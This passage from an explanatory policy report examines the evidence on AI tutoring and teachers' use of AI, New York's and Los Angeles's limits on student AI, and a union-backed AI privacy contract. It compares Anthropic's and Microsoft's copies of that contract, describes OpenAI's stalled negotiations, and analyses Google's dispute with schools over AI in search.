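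Two American studies of sixth-graders also found gains, with a tool called Coursemojo that asks questions and gives feedback during reading and writing lessons. One study included 2,045 students at 12 schools, and the other included 2,771 at 13 schools (Schechter and colleagues, 2025). Students who used the tool scored about 8 points higher on their state tests in the first study and about 10.5 points higher in the second, but those in the second did no better on a different reading test. Neither study assigned the tool at random, so both are weaker evidence than the trials.

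Together, these studies refute Golin's claim that there is no evidence of AI teaching children effectively. They don't come close to showing that a typical product will do so. For most schools, the American math trial is probably the better guide to the effects of adding a chatbot to software students already use.

Many students may hardly use AI anyway. In two randomized trials of AI tutoring, 40% to 47% of students never opened the platform, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week, according to Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. The strongest results in tutoring came when AI supported a human tutor. In one such trial, by Wang and colleagues (2025), with 900 tutors and 1,800 American students, giving tutors live suggestions from an AI raised their students' mastery of lesson topics by 4 to 14 percentage points.

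### Does the evidence support the line at eighth grade?

Chris Agnew, one of the Stanford reviewers, said in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there is very little research on AI in early childhood or pre-K. Among the student-facing studies that Walker and colleagues summarize, none that gives ages or grades included children below fifth grade. Nobody can currently show that a chatbot helps a seven-year-old learn to read, or that it does harm, so a pause seems reasonable to me. Young children have plenty of other ways to learn to read, and a school loses little by waiting a year.

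New York's ban is harder to justify for grades 6 to 8. The Sierra Leone trial and the Coursemojo studies, which found some of the clearest gains, involved students in the grades where the city has stopped all use. The harm in the Turkish trial and the chatbot's poor results in England were among high school students, whom the city still allows to use AI a little. The research gives no particular reason to draw the line after eighth grade. New York's stated reason is that AI can get in the way of human interaction and hands-on learning when children are young. That may be right, but these studies mostly measured test scores and didn't examine this question.

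For older students, the evidence supports short, supervised use of AI for a specific purpose, which is roughly what New York's pilots allow. It doesn't support giving everyone an open chatbot for homework. Los Angeles has ruled out both, so its committee will have no local results to consider when it makes recommendations in the spring.

New York's pilots might not produce very good evidence. The district is still developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan" for them. High schools apply to take part, so the classes that get the tools may have more enthusiastic teachers than those that don't, in which case a simple comparison would make the software look better than it is. If more classes apply than the district can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the classes that were chosen with those that weren't on a test taken without AI. Because of the April deadline,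 the coalition will also see at most about seven months of results.

No study in the review shows whether gains from AI last beyond the short term. The review also has little evidence on how routine use affects children's emotional lives. It includes one trial of companion chatbots, which both New York and the Standard prohibit. Using companions for 14 days improved 134 university students' confidence in social situations (Chan et al., 2026). A two-week trial with adults doesn't justify giving a companion to a lonely 13-year-old, so the bans are sensible precautions, though they aren't based on trials that found harm.

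Both cities let teachers keep using AI, presumably because they assume this is the safer choice. Some evidence supports this. Roy and colleagues (2024) studied 259 science teachers at 68 schools in England and found that ChatGPT, with a guide to using it, cut lesson preparation time by 25 minutes a week, or 31%, with no detected loss of quality. In a trial of 874 American teachers, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that students finished more assignments when their teachers received AI summaries of student progress, although scores didn't improve.

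A Turkish trial of teachers' AI use by Sungu and colleagues (2026) is more worrying. For one semester, some of the 193 teachers had a GPT-4o chatbot for planning, feedback and other work, while the rest taught as usual. Their 2,816 students, in grades 5 to 12, weren't told that teachers were using AI. Students of the teachers with the chatbot became less motivated and somewhat less confident. Average exam scores didn't change overall, but they fell among students whose teachers had performed below the median before the trial.

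The teachers had mostly used the chatbot to produce class materials, which they accepted with little revision. The researchers suspect this was the problem, though the trial can't prove it, and a newer model might write better worksheets. If they are right, a ban on student-facing AI won't protect students from the effects of teachers' careless use. Much would then depend on whether training like the Academy's gets teachers to revise the chatbot's output, which no trial in the review has tested.

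## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google: who else has accepted the terms

The Standard binds only the companies that sign it, but a teacher might plan a lesson with Claude, try out a quiz in ChatGPT and send her class to Google for research, all in one day. Anthropic accepted the terms for its teacher product in November 2026. OpenAI was still negotiating with the AFT in September, and Google has not signed.

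### Anthropic's agreement

Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026. It is free for verified K-12 educators in the United States until 30 July 2028, according to Anthropic's help page *Claude for Teachers*. Besides the chatbot, teachers get lesson-planning tools, academic standards for all 50 states, and the agentic programs Claude Code and Cowork. Students cannot have accounts.

The AFT and the UFT announced Anthropic's agreement on 10 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which relies on the AFT's press release, lists three enforceable principles on student data, educators' control over important decisions, and plain-language information. Anthropic must comply with all ten principles in the contract.

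Anthropic signed its own copy of the contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction rather than filling in one of the blank entries in Microsoft's. Anthropic's copy has 29 pages and Microsoft's has 31, and both are labeled "September 2026, Version 1.0". The preamble, the definitions and the opening of the training ban are the same, so Anthropic may not train on de-identified essays either. Because the contracts define Telemetry Data the same way, the gap around the word "generative" affects both companies.

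Because the copies are separate, the Academy could later agree on an amendment with one company and not the other, and two products that both "meet the Standard" would then follow different rules. Each copy also has an addendum for notes on that company's products, and Microsoft's contains its exemption for Speaker Coach. A district that uses both suppliers should read both copies.

*Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reported that the agreement took effect on the day it was announced, so its two-year term ends in November 2028, two months after Microsoft's. The free offer ends more than three months before Anthropic's term does, so a district should ask what Anthropic will charge afterwards.

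### Automatic coverage

According to the AFT, the Standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. Microsoft's customers have to request it. If amending its agreement takes each district ten hours of staff and legal time, automatic coverage would save a thousand districts 10,000 hours.

Anthropic had an easier job than Microsoft because its product was only four months old and districts accept standard K-12 terms when they join, while Microsoft has many older agreements with local changes. Even so, Anthropic's approach weakens the case for making every district ask.

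However, the contract's wording doesn't fit the AFT's description very well. Anthropic's copy, like Microsoft's, requires the company to offer the protections "upon request" and applies the ten principles to a customer "who has opted in". Under those clauses alone, a district would still have to ask, so automatic coverage must rest on another provision or a separate promise. Anthropic's help page explained the K-12 terms in late November without mentioning the Standard.

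The AFT may still be right, since Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said the company would honor the agreement. But if a dispute arose in 2027, a district would want to rely on the wording of its own agreement rather than a press release. It should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the Standard applies, which is much less work than negotiating an amendment. Districts that joined after 10 November have an extra reason to ask, because the AFT described only agreements that already existed.

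### Teachers who sign up by themselves

Ms. Reyes can also get Claude for Teachers without her district by verifying her school email address and accepting the K-12 terms herself. The Standard probably doesn't cover her account, because a covered product requires "an agreement between the educational entity and the AI Provider", and a single teacher isn't an educational entity. She would still have Anthropic's promise not to train on her conversations, but her district would have no rights under the Standard if Anthropic broke that promise.

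Anthropic's help page also makes the teacher the "Controller" of the data she submits. That is an odd role for her, since teachers usually have no authority to decide which companies may receive their students' records.

This problem was easy to foresee from the July launch, when one of Anthropic's examples had a teacher uploading a class roster, diagnostic data, attendance records and her own notes. "That is where I hit pause," Reimers wrote in *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I Have Questions*, on the blog of the education group TCEA. Anthropic now tells teachers with individual accounts, on its help page, to leave out identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorized them to make that decision, which is consistent with its August warning about FERPA.

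To follow that advice, Ms. Reyes has to do more than delete Dana's name, because the family details could still identify Dana. Without authorization, Ms. Reyes should keep the essay out of Claude. She could still ask Claude for a lesson on ending a personal essay, with made-up examples.

Anthropic also created a version for schools and districts, in which the district handles the terms and the privacy agreement (*Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*). Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), which took effect on 28 August, makes state law govern the agreement and drops arbitration where state law forbids it. Individual teachers don't get these changes.

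When a district joins, any accounts teachers have already verified with its email domain move into the district's organization. This would bring Ms. Reyes under an agreement that the Standard can cover. It would also let the district's chief administrator turn on a tool for reading or deleting her chats. If she has used Claude to draft a complaint about her principal, she would want to know about the tool before the move.

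### Anthropic's own terms beside the Standard

Anthropic already made several promises in its K-12 terms. The table sets them beside the Standard as Microsoft signed it.

| Matter | Anthropic's K-12 terms | The Standard in Microsoft's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training on what users submit or on Claude's replies | No use of Covered Data to improve any AI model, even after de-identification, except for safety |
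| Deletion | Within 30 days after a district leaves, unless the law requires retention | Within 180 days of a district's request, with a separate limit for backups |
| New subprocessors | Advance notice, with 15 days to object | "Reasonable advance notice", with no number of days |
| Audits | A district may audit Anthropic's controls once a year | Reports and log access, mainly for the Academy |

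The Standard adds most to Anthropic's terms in its rules on model training. Anthropic's terms protect "Inputs" and "Outputs", while the Standard also protects metadata, behavioral signals and anything derived from them. For example, Anthropic's terms might not forbid training a model on records of which lesson plans teachers rewrote most often, but the Standard would, unless the company had first turned the records into telemetry.

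Anthropic's terms are better on deletion and audits. The annual audit would be useful in a case like Microsoft's hypothetical engineer, if "controls" includes the systems that keep customer data out of training. A district should keep these terms when the Standard applies, but the deletion period is short, so a district that leaves should export its data promptly.

Much of the Standard has little relevance to a product that students can't use. Dana can't form an attachment to Claude for Teachers or have it hand in her worksheet. The harder cases involve teachers using Claude Code and Cowork, which can take actions and are also ordinary products for programmers and office workers. Anthropic could argue that they remain general-purpose tools even inside a teacher's account. A district could reply that it received them as features of a product for educators. That seems the better argument, but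 it would be safer to have Anthropic confirm it too.

Administrators can also choose which connectors teachers may use. A connector links Claude to another company's service, such as MagicSchool or Canva for Education. The district should check each one, because a teacher who sends class material through a connector may be giving it to a company that hasn't signed the Standard.

### OpenAI

OpenAI helps fund the Academy, and the AFT wanted it to sign from the beginning. At the September briefing, Weingarten said the union was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic (Education Week, 2026). "We want it to be an industry standard," she said. She told Fortune that both companies had "expressed willingness to do this kind of agreement" and that she hoped they would sign soon.

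Anthropic responded at the time with a statement about its work with the AFT. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's request for comment when the article appeared. In the November reports on Anthropic's agreement, OpenAI appears only as a partner in the Academy. A district cannot enforce a willingness to negotiate, and the AFT has not disclosed which terms the two sides were discussing.

The Academy evidently had OpenAI in mind when it drafted the contract. Microsoft's copy uses OpenAI's programming interface as its example of zero data retention. Zero retention is good for privacy, but the customer has to keep its own records, which could make a complaint harder to prove. If a chatbot gave a student dangerous advice and nobody had saved the conversation, the district would have only her account of it.

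The training ban already applies to OpenAI when Microsoft supplies an OpenAI model as part of a covered product. If Dana pastes the same essay into ChatGPT, OpenAI's own terms apply instead. OpenAI's product for educators, ChatGPT for Teachers, competes with the product described in EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers*. A district that uses ChatGPT for Teachers should compare its terms with the Standard's on de-identified data, telemetry and deletion, and ask OpenAI to add whatever is missing. A company can accept the Standard's terms in a district's contract before signing with the Academy.

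### Google and the search engine

Google's dispute with schools began when it turned on its Gemini chatbot by default for many K-12 students who use Google Classroom, its system for assignments and class communication. Google announced the change in August 2026, and New York and Los Angeles announced their limits on student AI a few weeks later.

In early November Google reversed its default, saying it would turn off both Gemini and search for K-12 students unless administrators enabled them. The change begins in January, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*. But Google would not offer schools a version of search without AI. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said a school that "simply wants AI off" could choose "to not have Search on at all".

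Many parents and teachers saw this as a threat. Lila Byock, the founder of Schools Beyond Screens, called it "bullying" and a "hostile ultimatum". If a school declined, its students would see a message from the school saying that search was unavailable, so some families might blame the principal for Google's decision.

Google replied that it was responding to schools that had asked for more control. It said they could turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still use search. Search would still include AI Overview, which puts a generated summary among the results, and AI Mode, which lets the user converse with a chatbot. Google also plans a "guided learning" feature that takes students through a problem step by step without giving quick answers. The company said it shared concerns about students using AI to "shortcut learning".

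Los Angeles acted before January. Parents from Schools Beyond Screens raised the issue at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on 13 November, and by the following Monday the district had removed AI Overview from school devices. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) reported in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* that the district made no announcement. The district later described the change as a temporary step to keep searches "age-appropriate and safe". It had already disabled AI Mode for students at the start of the school year.

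The district probably used another company's tool, and Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly developed browser plug-ins for the same purpose. Such a plug-in can find the summary on the results page and hide it before the student sees it, leaving the links below in place. If Google changes the page's layout, someone has to update the plug-in. Google also still receives the student's search when the summary is hidden.

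These workarounds cast doubt on Google's statement that it can't take AI out of search. Parents mostly object to the generated answers, which school districts have managed to remove without Google's help. Whether to offer schools an official switch for those answers therefore looks more like a business decision than a technical one. Google may well use AI in other ways that are difficult to remove, such as working out what a misspelled query means.

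Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off AI features without losing search. They wrote that press coverage of the decision made Google "look like we're punishing schools for not using AI". Google also faces a request for a federal investigation, which Democrats in Congress made in December.

A district that wants to limit AI has roughly these choices from January:

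| Choice | What students get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Google's new defaults alone | Neither Gemini nor Google search | Students need another way to do research |
| Turn on search but not Gemini | Search with Google's AI features | Generated answers remain |
| Turn on search and hide the summaries | Ordinary links, as long as the tool works | The district depends on a workaround |
| Change to another search engine | Whatever that company offers | The other engine may have AI answers too |

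Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer in Los Angeles, told the committee that the district could change its default search engine "literally overnight". He is probably right about search. Replacing Chromebooks, Google Docs and Google Classroom would take far longer, and Google's strength in schools comes largely from those products.

### What the Standard would have changed

If Google had signed the Standard in September, the contract would have had little effect on search, because it excludes general-purpose products, including search engines. The exclusion also covers AI Overview, which Google designed for everyone who searches the web, and would apply to Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

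Guided learning could qualify because it coaches students through schoolwork, even though the search engine that contains it doesn't. Students on a managed Chromebook would also normally meet the sign-in requirement.

On that reading, Google would have to give notice before it activated guided learning, and would have to let administrators switch it off. But a district could then turn off guided learning, which makes a student work through a problem, while AI Overview, which may just give her the answer, stayed on.

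Even a definition broad enough to cover all of Google search might not have solved the problem. Principle 4 requires a company to let districts "enable or disable" its educational products. Google could have said that districts may disable search, which is the choice they dislike. Principle 9 gives administrators control over individual features, but only new or materially changed ones, and AI Overview was already part of search before September 2026.

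The rules against lock-in wouldn't have helped much either, because a district that loses Google search can still use a competitor. The contract doesn't stop a company from making one service conditional on accepting another.

The rules would have mattered more for Gemini in August if it counted as a covered product. Google could have disputed that, because Gemini, like Copilot Chat, is a general assistant that many people use outside school. If Gemini was covered, Google would have had to notify districts and give them controls by grade and age, but it could still have turned the chatbot on and left administrators to turn it off. Google's new default, which keeps Gemini off until an administrator enables it, is stricter than the Standard requires for an ordinary chatbot.

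The next version of the Standard could deal with disputes like this by adding a one-sentence clause that lets a district turn off a generative AI feature and keep the rest of the service on the same terms, unless the service cannot work without that feature. The company would have to prove that the exception applies. Google would probably resist such a clause, and Microsoft might too, since it has added Copilot to much of the office software that schools already use. The clause would also have to cover general-purpose products, which both signed contracts leave out.
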